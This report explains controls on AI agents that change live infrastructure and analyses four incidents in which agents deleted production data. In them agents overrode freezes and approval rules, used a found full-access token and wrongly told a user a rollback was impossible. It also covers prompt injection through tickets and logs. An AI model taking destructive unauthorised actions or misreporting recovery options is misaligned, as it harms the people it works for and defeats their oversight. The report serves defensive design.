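# Human approval and other controls on AI agents that change production infrastructure

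## AI agents on live systems and the layer that controls them

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. Production infrastructure is the live servers, databases, networks and cloud accounts that real users depend on. For most of computing history, only people and the fixed scripts they wrote could change it. Agents now also restart services, shift traffic and edit network routes. A control layer sits between the agent and the live system. This software governs what the model reads, what it can reach, what form its requests take, which checks they must pass and when a person must approve them. Engineers disagree about how this layer should work, particularly about how much of the work a person should do.

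AI agents have only recently been allowed to change live systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at first advised customers to give read-only permissions to its DevOps Agent, which investigates faults. The agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026). *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an internal Google agent that has run across thousands of incidents. It waits for a person's approval on critical operations and acts alone on minor ones. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the job of keeping services running.) Most companies are more cautious. In May 2026, Bob Laliberte of TheCube Research surveyed 330 IT professionals about AI in networking decisions. According to TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a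 deterministic dilemma*, 60% had the AI recommend a fix that a person then triggered, and 28.5% let it act on its own, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys.

### Operational work and the agent loop

Operational work keeps a service running after someone has written it. Deploying puts a new version of the software, or a new configuration, onto the live servers. Scaling adds or removes capacity as demand changes. Repairing a service can mean restarting it, returning it to an earlier version or diverting traffic away from a failing machine. Cleaning up consists largely of deleting what nobody needs any more, such as idle servers, finished jobs and old copies of code.

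Agents do most of this work through short typed commands. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the company's Azure SRE Agent can run any command that a person could run through the command line of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A single line can restart a web application, resize a machine or give an account new permissions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex to explain how an agent comes to run such a command. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and returning its output. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the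 model produces a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model produces text, and other software turns that text into actions on a server. That software, usually called the harness, can therefore refuse, alter or delay any request the model makes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews harnesses and treats the degree of autonomy as a harness setting that can be adjusted for each task and each tool. The control layer is the part of the harness that governs the agent's actions, together with any later checks at the cloud provider or on the server itself.

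The loop puts command output into the same prompt as the engineer's instructions, so the prompt can also include a log line or support ticket written by a stranger. A control may not cover every tool. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own limits.

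### Controls that operations teams already had

Operations teams had built defences against people deleting the wrong database long before agents arrived. The most basic is a permission system, which lists what each identity may do. Good practice is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its current task needs. AWS applied this to its agent by advising customers to leave any service their applications do not use out of the agent's permissions, and to name specific actions instead of using a wildcard that covers them all.

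Teams also keep a staging environment, a working copy of the system where mistakes do not harm customers. This works only if credentials for the copy do not work on the live system, so AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* recommends a separate agent set-up for each environment, with no shared roles. A dry run shows what a change would do without making it. Google requires a dry-run mode in any system that agents will use, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can see the blast radius, meaning how much would be harmed if the action were wrong.

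In peer review, a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. The change is usually submitted as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can comment on and accept or reject. In a version AWS has published for agents, its DevOps Agent diagnoses the fault, a coding tool writes the fix and opens a pull request, and a person must approve the change before it is deployed. Many teams add a gradual rollout, which sends the change to a small share of servers first.

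All of these apply to agents too, though people designed them for the pace of human work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that an agent's speed lets a failure spread further before anyone can react, and that people reviewing machine-written code line by line end up approving it without properly checking it once the volume grows fourfold or more.

### Five points at which a control layer can act

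The control layer can intervene at five points as a request passes from the model's input to the server's action.

- Context is everything the model reads, and the control layer can choose what goes into it. Google's alert software, for example, spends about two minutes attaching recent rollouts and similar past incidents to an alert before a person or another agent takes it up.
- Scope is the set of actions and targets that the agent is technically able to use. AWS's agent will not delete a database table even if its permissions allow the deletion and an operator has approved it, as Takayama found in AWS's documentation.
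- Output format is the shape that a request must take. In a system that He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, built and tried against a simulated target, a request to take a machine out of service has exactly two fields: the machine's name and the version of its record that the agent expects to find.
- Validation is an automatic test of the request before it runs. When a Google agent wants to divert traffic from a group of servers, separate software first verifies that enough capacity remains elsewhere.
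- Human approval is a pause in which a person allows or refuses the action. The example in Microsoft's *Run modes* names the application that the agent wants to restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny.

Microsoft treats scope and approval as separate conditions and requires both. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and the run mode determines whether it has to ask first. The two can overlap, because an agent that lacks a permission can ask a person to lend it temporary access. If the person agrees, that approval also widens the agent's scope.

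### Why an agent may act dangerously

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands, and keeps an internal log of the agent's misbehaviour.

The first problem is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. In one case from the log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic considers such actions hard to catch because they resemble ordinary problem-solving.

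In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges the blast radius of an action, meaning how much the action can affect. It mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's code branch for its own. Honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeager behaviour. When a user told one agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. It guessed which job was the user's, as in an honest mistake, but it also decided not to ask, which is overeager.

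Prompt injection is text that someone plants in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent. The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

Anthropic's defence is to block the action, whatever the reason for it. The reason matters more for controls that act earlier. An accurate label saying that a server is shared may well prevent an honest mistake, but it will do little to stop an agent that knows the server is shared and judges the action helpful anyway. With prompt injection, each document added to the context gives an attacker another place to insert instructions.

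### One faulty node

A small example shows how these failures arise. A service runs on three nodes (machines in a cluster), with one copy on each. At least two copies must be running or customers get errors. Node 3 has a failing disk, but its copy still works. An engineer asks an agent to drain node 3, which means stopping new work from landing there and clearing off what is already running, so that somebody can replace the disk. There is no spare machine, so until node 3 comes back, the service has only two copies and cannot lose another without customers getting errors.

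The numbers match an example in *Disruptions*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, the open-source software that many companies use to run services on clusters. A service's owner can declare a disruption budget, which in this example requires at least two of three copies to stay available. If an administrator drains one node and starts on the next before a replacement copy is ready, the second drain has to wait. Administrators can also run several drains in parallel, according to Kubernetes' *Safely Drain a Node*, and any that would take the service below its budget have to wait. But the owner has to set up the budget, and it covers only some of what can go wrong.

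An agent can make a harmful change because its context is outdated or has been tampered with. Suppose it relies on a status page that is ten minutes old, and a colleague has since taken node 1 down for an upgrade. Draining node 3 looks safe but leaves only one copy. Or an attacker might plant an instruction in the ticket about the disk to drain node 1 as well. He and Yu assume that an attacker may control the text of tickets, operating manuals and tool responses, and that filtering this text reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

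The engineer's request concerned one node, but the agent's permissions probably extend further. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, the ready-made permission set for its agent's changes, allows almost every action outside identity and account management, on every resource. However, AWS limits the agent's credentials to the approved operation each time it acts. Without that limit, a stalled drain is dangerous because an agent could get past it by deleting the copies of the service directly. The Kubernetes documentation warns that direct deletion bypasses the disruption budget. Stalls are also likely during repairs, since by default a drain can wait for unhealthy copies to recover. The documentation recommends changing that default so that a misbehaving application does not hold up the drain.

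An agent's output format matters because free-form commands let it select targets by pattern, and a careless pattern can match all three nodes instead of one. Anthropic's log includes a similar case, in which a user asked for old branches to be cleaned up and the agent built a pattern and issued a delete for the remote branches that matched. If the agent has to fill in a form that accepts only one node name, it can't select several nodes by mistake, but it can still enter the wrong name.

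Validation can fail even when the check is correct. He and Yu describe two agents with approval to drain different nodes of a healthy three-node service. Each check finds three copies running and passes, so both drains go ahead, leaving one copy. To prevent this, the cluster has to test the condition and make the change at the same instant. A different problem arises if an agent drains node 3 but the connection times out before the reply arrives, because the agent cannot tell whether the drain succeeded. Draining node 3 again would probably do no harm, but if the agent concludes that node 3 is stuck and drains node 2 instead, it causes an outage.

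The remaining control is the engineer's approval. After a run of routine requests, the engineer may approve one without reading it, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. Even careful reading is not enough if nothing ties the permission to the exact request. In He and Yu's example, an agent gets approval to drain a test node, then presents that valid permission with a request to drain a production database node. Two tasks might also present the same permission at once, and both will get through unless the checkpoints share a record of its use.

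Most engineers would agree that each of these failures is possible, but they disagree about where to put the effort. Advocates of fixed limits and checks want a credential that reaches only node 3, and a rule outside the agent's control that blocks any drain leaving fewer than two copies. Advocates of human approval want a person to decide on every consequential action, because someone who knows the business may know that tonight is a bad night to run on two nodes. Advocates of automated review want a second AI model to allow or block most of the agent's actions, because nobody can read hundreds of requests carefully. Advocates of fast recovery accept that some wrong drains will get through, and would focus on detecting them within seconds and returning the node to service.

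## Accidents on live systems and the controls that were missing

The drain of node 3 was invented, but agents have deleted real databases. Four accidents between July 2025 and July 2026 have accounts detailed enough to compare. The accounts come from interested parties: customers who had lost data, suppliers defending their products, and unnamed employees talking to a newspaper. The parties mostly agree on what the agent did but not on who was at fault.

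### Replit, July 2025

Fortune reported on 23 July 2025 that an AI agent from Replit had wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database. The agent builds and runs software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying it out and posting about it on social media. The agent ran commands against the database even though the project was under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system.

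The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He could not tell whether the agent had made up the answer or did not know what recovery options it had. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. A less persistent user might have given up on recoverable data.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had panicked at empty query results and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. This explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, writing that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback,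 and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a customer-facing AWS system in mid-December. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China. Amazon employees also told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools.

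Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the event had briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 geographic regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. It said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user or program takes on) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon also said, in comments quoted by Engadget, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

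The two versions conflict over the second event and over how serious the first one was, but are otherwise compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, and an agent can choose a destructive step that an overly broad role then permits. Amazon is right that a script or an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. But a script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, while an agent can decide to do so on its own. Excess permissions that did no harm for years are therefore riskier once an agent has them.

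It is unclear from Amazon's statement whether Kiro asked for approval before this deletion. Either a person approved the deletion that caused the outage, or something had disabled or bypassed Kiro's default of asking first. These possibilities have opposite implications for how far to rely on human approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that one engineer could previously make such a change without a colleague reviewing it.

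### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the accident the day after it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the post, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

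To do so, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program may act. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. The agent sent a single request containing the token, the delete command and the volume's identifier. Railway's software deleted the production volume, and apparently the customer's backups, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

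The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after an announcement Railway made on 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails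 fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Crane's post confirmed the recovery but didn't say whether anything was still missing, so the claim that it was complete depends on Railway's account.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups and the token. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane also complained that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to one project and one environment, but conceded that the set-up screen did not make the choice obvious.

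The narrower tokens might not have helped, however, because most tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in how much of an account they reach, not in which operations they allow. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them would have needed access to the production environment, and it could probably have deleted the volume there too. Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

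When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science cautions against treating this as insight into the agent's behaviour, because models produce such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation. The request itself is better evidence than the agent's explanation. The agent's search for another credential after a login problem also matches an incident in Anthropic's log of overeager behaviour.

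### A developer's Supabase database, July 2026

The best-described case from the second half of 2026 is small and rests on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* for the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content without supervision.

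The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through stored scripts called migrations. It ran "migrate diff", a command that sounds like a harmless comparison. One of the command's settings takes the address of a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent entered the live database's address there, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their data, including users and reviews, and two tables were not recreated because the old migrations didn't include them.

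The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was to blame. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer restored 96 pages with the help of another model. A further 21 pages had no backup, but a program had generated them and could regenerate them within minutes. The site had almost no users. Rambler also reports that Claude had suggested the request that led to the deletion, after analysing the project's code.

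### Which controls would have stopped the deletions

In the table below, a control "would have stopped" the action if the deletion would have failed no matter how confident the agent was. A control "would have slowed" the action if the agent could have satisfied it and continued, or if a person asked to approve the action would have had little reason to object. "Written only" means the control existed as text for the model to read, and nothing enforced it.

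| Control point | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Written only: the freeze | Unknown | Written only: rules against guessing and destructive commands | Would have slowed: a label marking the database as live |
| Scope | Would have stopped: no route from development to live data | Would have stopped: a narrower role | Would have stopped: a token for domain changes only | Would have stopped: read-only access |
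| Output format | Would have slowed: a field naming the database | Would have slowed: a field naming the environment | Would have slowed: a field naming the environment | Would have stopped: no setting for a shadow database |
| Validation | Would have stopped: software that rejects changes during a freeze | Would have stopped: a rule against deleting an environment in use | Would have stopped: a rule against deleting a volume in use | Would have stopped: a test that the scratch database is not the live one |
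| Human approval | Written only: an instruction to ask first | Unknown whether Kiro asked; peer review might have stopped it | Would probably have stopped: nobody had asked for a deletion | Would probably only have slowed: the command looked like a comparison |

Scope and validation do best in the table, though hindsight makes them look better than they otherwise would. A rule against emptying the live database through a shadow-database setting is easy to write after somebody has done it. Tight limits can also interfere with the work. The Supabase developer wanted the agent to repair the database. Read-only access would have prevented that, so the agent would have needed a copy to work on. At Replit the limit would have interfered much less, since an agent working in development seldom needs to delete live records.

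The written rules at PocketOS were weaker than they first appear. The rule that the agent cited as evidence of its own fault bans destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Its wording does not cover cloud volumes, and the agent applied the rule to one only after the accident. The model could have disobeyed even a perfectly worded rule. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Experiments on how well models obey them are relevant to the case for limits the agent cannot change.

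A stricter format helps most when the agent mistakes one target for another. Railway's interface accepted a volume identifier without requiring the agent to name the volume's environment. If the agent had been required to name it and had written "staging", software could have compared that with the volume's actual environment and refused the request. The same field would have done little to stop Kiro, which, according to the Financial Times, deleted the environment it was trying to delete.

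Whether human approval would have prevented these accidents depends on what the approver would have seen. At PocketOS, an engineer who had asked for help with a staging problem would have had good reason to question any deletion, even without recognising the volume's identifier. In the July case, the engineer would have seen a comparison command with a long database address in one of its settings. Antipov recommends manual confirmation for Prisma's migration commands, but the person confirming would have needed to know what Prisma does to a shadow database.

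Having to type "DELETE" to confirm an action slows a person down, but an agent can type it easily. Crane therefore asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent by text message or email. He also points out that Cursor advertises protection against destructive commands and recommends human approval for privileged ones. Cursor had made no public statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

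Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion on its website dashboard, which people normally used, but not on the programming interface the agent used. Deleting a volume through the dashboard gave the customer 48 hours to undo it. The interface deleted the volume at once, because scripts had always relied on it to carry out commands as given. Railway extended the 48-hour period to the interface within days, as it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). This would not have stopped the agent, and the service would presumably still have gone down, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself.

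The companies responded with different kinds of controls. Replit separated its databases, which limits what an agent can reach. Amazon required a second engineer's review, and Railway made deletions reversible. Prisma removed the dangerous functions. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces a version of Prisma with no reset command and no shadow database. Each company changed the part of the system it controlled, so these choices are weak evidence about which control works best.

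### What the cases cannot show about frequency

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these cases, because they don't show how many changes agents made over the same period. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the AI security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, which could be a large or tiny share of those changes.

The useful denominator for an accident rate is the number of changes an agent makes to live systems, preferably with deletions counted separately. A team at Amazon uses an agent to investigate alarms on the service behind Kiro, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). Dividing accidents by all those calls would make agents look far safer than they are when they change something.

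Publicity also affects which cases are available to study. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment, and Crane publicly complained to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The Kiro outage reached the press about two months afterwards, through people who talked to a newspaper. Other accidents get almost no attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo wrote that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. The thread has no replies. The report is unconfirmed, and Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review.

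TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on a personal computer and told it to leave the original files alone. Ten went smoothly, but in the eleventh the agent followed folder links out of a test copy and deleted about 48,000 working files. Successful work rarely makes the news, and the first ten jobs were reported only because the eleventh went wrong.

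Early reports can overstate the lasting harm. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry, lists "significant data loss". The entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery, and its text is labelled as AI-generated. In February 2026, Claude Code and Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, deleted the database and automated snapshots of DataTalks.Club's course platform. The AI Incident Database records that 2.5 years of data were in jeopardy, but also that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot later. The number of deletions would therefore be a poor measure of how much data people permanently lost.

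The cases also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than the scripts and engineers they replace. In October 2025, two months before the Kiro incident, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services. Engadget notes that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software. A fair comparison would need the accident rates of agents, scripts and engineers doing similar work with similar permissions. Use is also changing quickly. Amazon's managers set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro, so accidents there could become more common even if each change became safer.

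The same selection limits what we can learn about controls from the table. In all four cases, the agent carried out the harmful action. Calculating a control's miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, also requires counting the harmful actions it blocked. Companies may have those in their logs, but an engineer who refuses an agent's request to delete a volume has little reason to write a post about it.

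## The case for limits the agent cannot change

Replit's agent had been told to wait for approval, and PocketOS's agent had rules against guessing. Both deleted live data anyway, because nothing outside the model stopped them. Advocates of fixed limits argue that credentials, networks and tool lists enforce boundaries that instructions only describe. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that if an agent technically can cross a boundary, a company has to assume that at some point it might.

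*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) designs controls for Kubernetes clusters on the worst-case assumption that an attacker already dictates every tool call the agent makes: "we grant the attacker the agent". Limits that hold under that assumption also hold against an agent that is overeager or mistaken, so nobody has to work out which kind of failure is happening. They also keep working when the company switches models, and they do not depend on an engineer being alert at 3 a.m.

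The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, along with the rule that "the default situation is lack of access". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes them, points out that coding agents usually start from the opposite default. Once installed, they can use whatever files, credentials and network connections their operator can.

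### What the agent should know

An agent that is about to drain node 3 needs to know where the other copies are running and whether a colleague has taken another node down. Withholding this information would make an honest mistake more likely. Advocates of fixed limits therefore accept that an agent may need to know a lot about a system, but they don't want that knowledge to give the agent any power over it. At PocketOS it did, because the agent got a working token by reading a file.

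Podala Narasimha proposes keeping passwords and tokens out of the agent's context. A separate program runs each tool, fetches the required credential and leaves it out of the output. The agent can then ask for a list of databases without seeing their passwords, so it can't leak them.

Giving an agent context it doesn't need adds risk because any of it may contain planted text. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that tests using only clean, accurate incident reports probably overstate how much autonomy is safe. Strangers can plant text even in logs, because a server that logs incoming requests also logs whatever text they contain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which such requests left misleading log entries, and operations agents that read them compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the logs before the agents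 read them blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

Assaraf suggests that teams decide what context to leave out by measuring whether each piece makes the agent succeed more often, and whether it also leads to more rule violations, successful injections or unnecessary access to data. Context that adds little success and a lot of risk should be left out. He also wants the agent to receive each item only when it is needed for the current step, with a record of its origin and an expiry date. An expiry date would have helped in the node example, where the agent relied on a status page that was ten minutes old.

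Podala Narasimha also splits the agent into a reader and a planner. The reader uses read-only tools to go through the logs and tickets, then passes a structured summary to the planner, which can propose changes but never receives the raw text. This makes it harder for a planted sentence to become a command, although the summary can still be misleading. Podala Narasimha concedes that the summary loses some nuance, which could matter when the clue to a strange fault is one odd line in a log.

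### Whether written rules bind an agent

Many teams write limits for a coding agent in a rules file, which the agent reads as part of its context. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public rules files written for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules its method found had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For instance, Claude Code can block a named command, but it has no built-in way to enforce "never commit secrets", because its controls do not inspect the content of a commit. Nothing in the file shows a developer which of these rules the software will enforce.

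Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how a 278-word rules file affected four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 small programs, each with a three-step task and tests that the agents could not see. Claude Code worked on all 20 and the others on about 12. The agents worked under three conditions: with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of the same length.

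Three of the agents also faced four temptations in separate tasks: a forbidden way around a blocked route, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send away an access token, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. For the first three, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the simulated service. The gate was a simple filter, with no AI model, that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri switched off the agents' usual permission prompts, so the study does not measure what those would have stopped.

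The agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without the file and 90.9% with it. Almost all of the drop came from Codex, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the others moved by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted. One required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. The other required any operation that might be repeated, such as a payment, to demand a unique key from the caller, so that a retry would not take effect twice. Codex added this requirement where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests never sent a key. Its reading was defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. But the other three agents read the same sentence differently, so a team could not rely on these written rules as it would on a firewall.

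The results on forbidden actions are much weaker. Behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request. However, an error in Dhuri's script applied the gate to every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so the study can't show how often agents would have crossed a boundary with the file but no gate. Fifteen runs per boundary in each condition were also too few for a statistical conclusion. A small result from the destructive-shortcut tasks favours the file. In all five runs without the rules, OpenCode used an access token it had found, while with the rules it tried once and the gate stopped it.

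Other experiments suggest that written rules have a strong but unreliable effect. Yan cites a review in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that turns a rules file into automatic checks. Compliance was 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt and 88.3% with the checks.

Agents also tend to use broader permissions than a task needs, especially when a tool fails. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with limited permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. The limited tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as a connection error. Six of the models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of the tasks, and infrastructure tasks had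 some of the highest rates. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in another 13 after trying one limited tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

The researchers then added a written instruction to prefer limited tools and to retry before reaching for a broader one. It helped the smaller models they tried it on, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated. The experiment predates the current generation of models, and the best of the eleven, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose a broad tool in only 7.1% of infrastructure tasks, compared with 64.3% for the worst, the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Still, operations agents exist to deal with failures, so they will often work under the conditions in which the instruction helped least.

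### What the agent can reach

Most agents have far more access than their current task needs. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream agents are authorised once, at the start of a session, to use every tool connected to them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but an ordinary access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every project the user can access. The paper also cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to copy its user's private projects to a public location. A token limited to reading the one project would have prevented it.

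*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an agent's permissions can be narrowed. For the drain of node 3, the agent should see a drain tool but not a tool for deleting databases. It should be able to call the drain tool only at the step that requires it, and only on node 3. The tool's output should leave out customer data. If the agent asks a second agent to read the disk's error log, that second agent should not be able to drain anything.

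The credential should also match the task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. This would have helped at PocketOS, because the token the agent found was left over from an earlier job and would have expired. But restricting what a credential can do matters more than making it expire quickly, because expiry does little to limit an agent that is using a fresh one. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token valid for five minutes would have lasted long enough.

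Agents usually start with read access. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent can list, view and watch the contents of its part of the cluster, but it can't read stored secrets, create new tokens or open a command line inside a running program, because each of these could give it further powers.

When an agent does need to make changes, advocates prefer narrow tools to a shell, which runs typed commands and can do almost anything. A drain tool that accepts one node name can only drain a node, while software that tries to block dangerous shell commands has to recognise every way of writing them. A team that gives its agent a shell can still limit the damage by restricting the account it runs under, since the permission system then blocks the action however the command is worded.

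A test system needs a network with no route to live systems, as well as separate credentials. Assaraf describes a recent incident in which a configuration error gave Google's Gemini internet access during a controlled cybersecurity test. Gemini entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf uses the case to argue for network isolation and lists of permitted targets. The incident also shows that people can set up a fixed limit wrongly, and here the model's own judgement ended the intrusion.

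### KAIJU's gate

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, turn these ideas into a formula. KAIJU is software that runs an agent's tool calls. The model draws up a plan, and separate code decides whether each call in it may go ahead. A call to tool *t*, with details *p*, on behalf of user *u*, runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

- *t* ∈ *S*
- *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)
- *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

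*S* is the scope, the list of tools the agent may use. *I* is the call's impact: 0 for reading, 1 for changing something and 2 for deleting it. The impact must not exceed either of two ceilings. The first, *σ*, is called intent and depends on who started the task. A routine scheduled job gets 0, a human operator gets 1, and an explicit override gets 2. The second, *c*, is an optional cap on the individual tool. *C* is clearance, a yes-or-no answer from an outside service on whether this user may touch the resource. If the service does not reply, the call fails.

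Parties other than the model set all of these values. An administrator's policy sets the scope and the caps, the source of the request sets the intent, and the tool's author declares the impact.

Suppose the engineer asks for node 3 to be drained, so the intent is 1. The scope contains a status tool, a drain tool and a tool that deletes copies of a service directly. Their authors have rated them 0, 1 and 2, and there are no individual caps. The gate would handle the following requests like this:

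| Request | In scope? | Impact and ceiling | Clearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the status of all nodes | Yes | 0 ≤ 1 | Allowed | Runs |
| Drain node 3 | Yes | 1 ≤ 1 | Allowed | Runs |
| Delete the copy on node 3 directly, to get past a stalled drain | Yes | 2 > 1 | Not consulted | Blocked |
| Drain node 3 as part of a scheduled nightly job | Yes | 1 > 0 | Not consulted | Blocked |
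| Drain node 1, because of an instruction planted in the ticket | Yes | 1 ≤ 1 | Depends on what the service knows | Uncertain |

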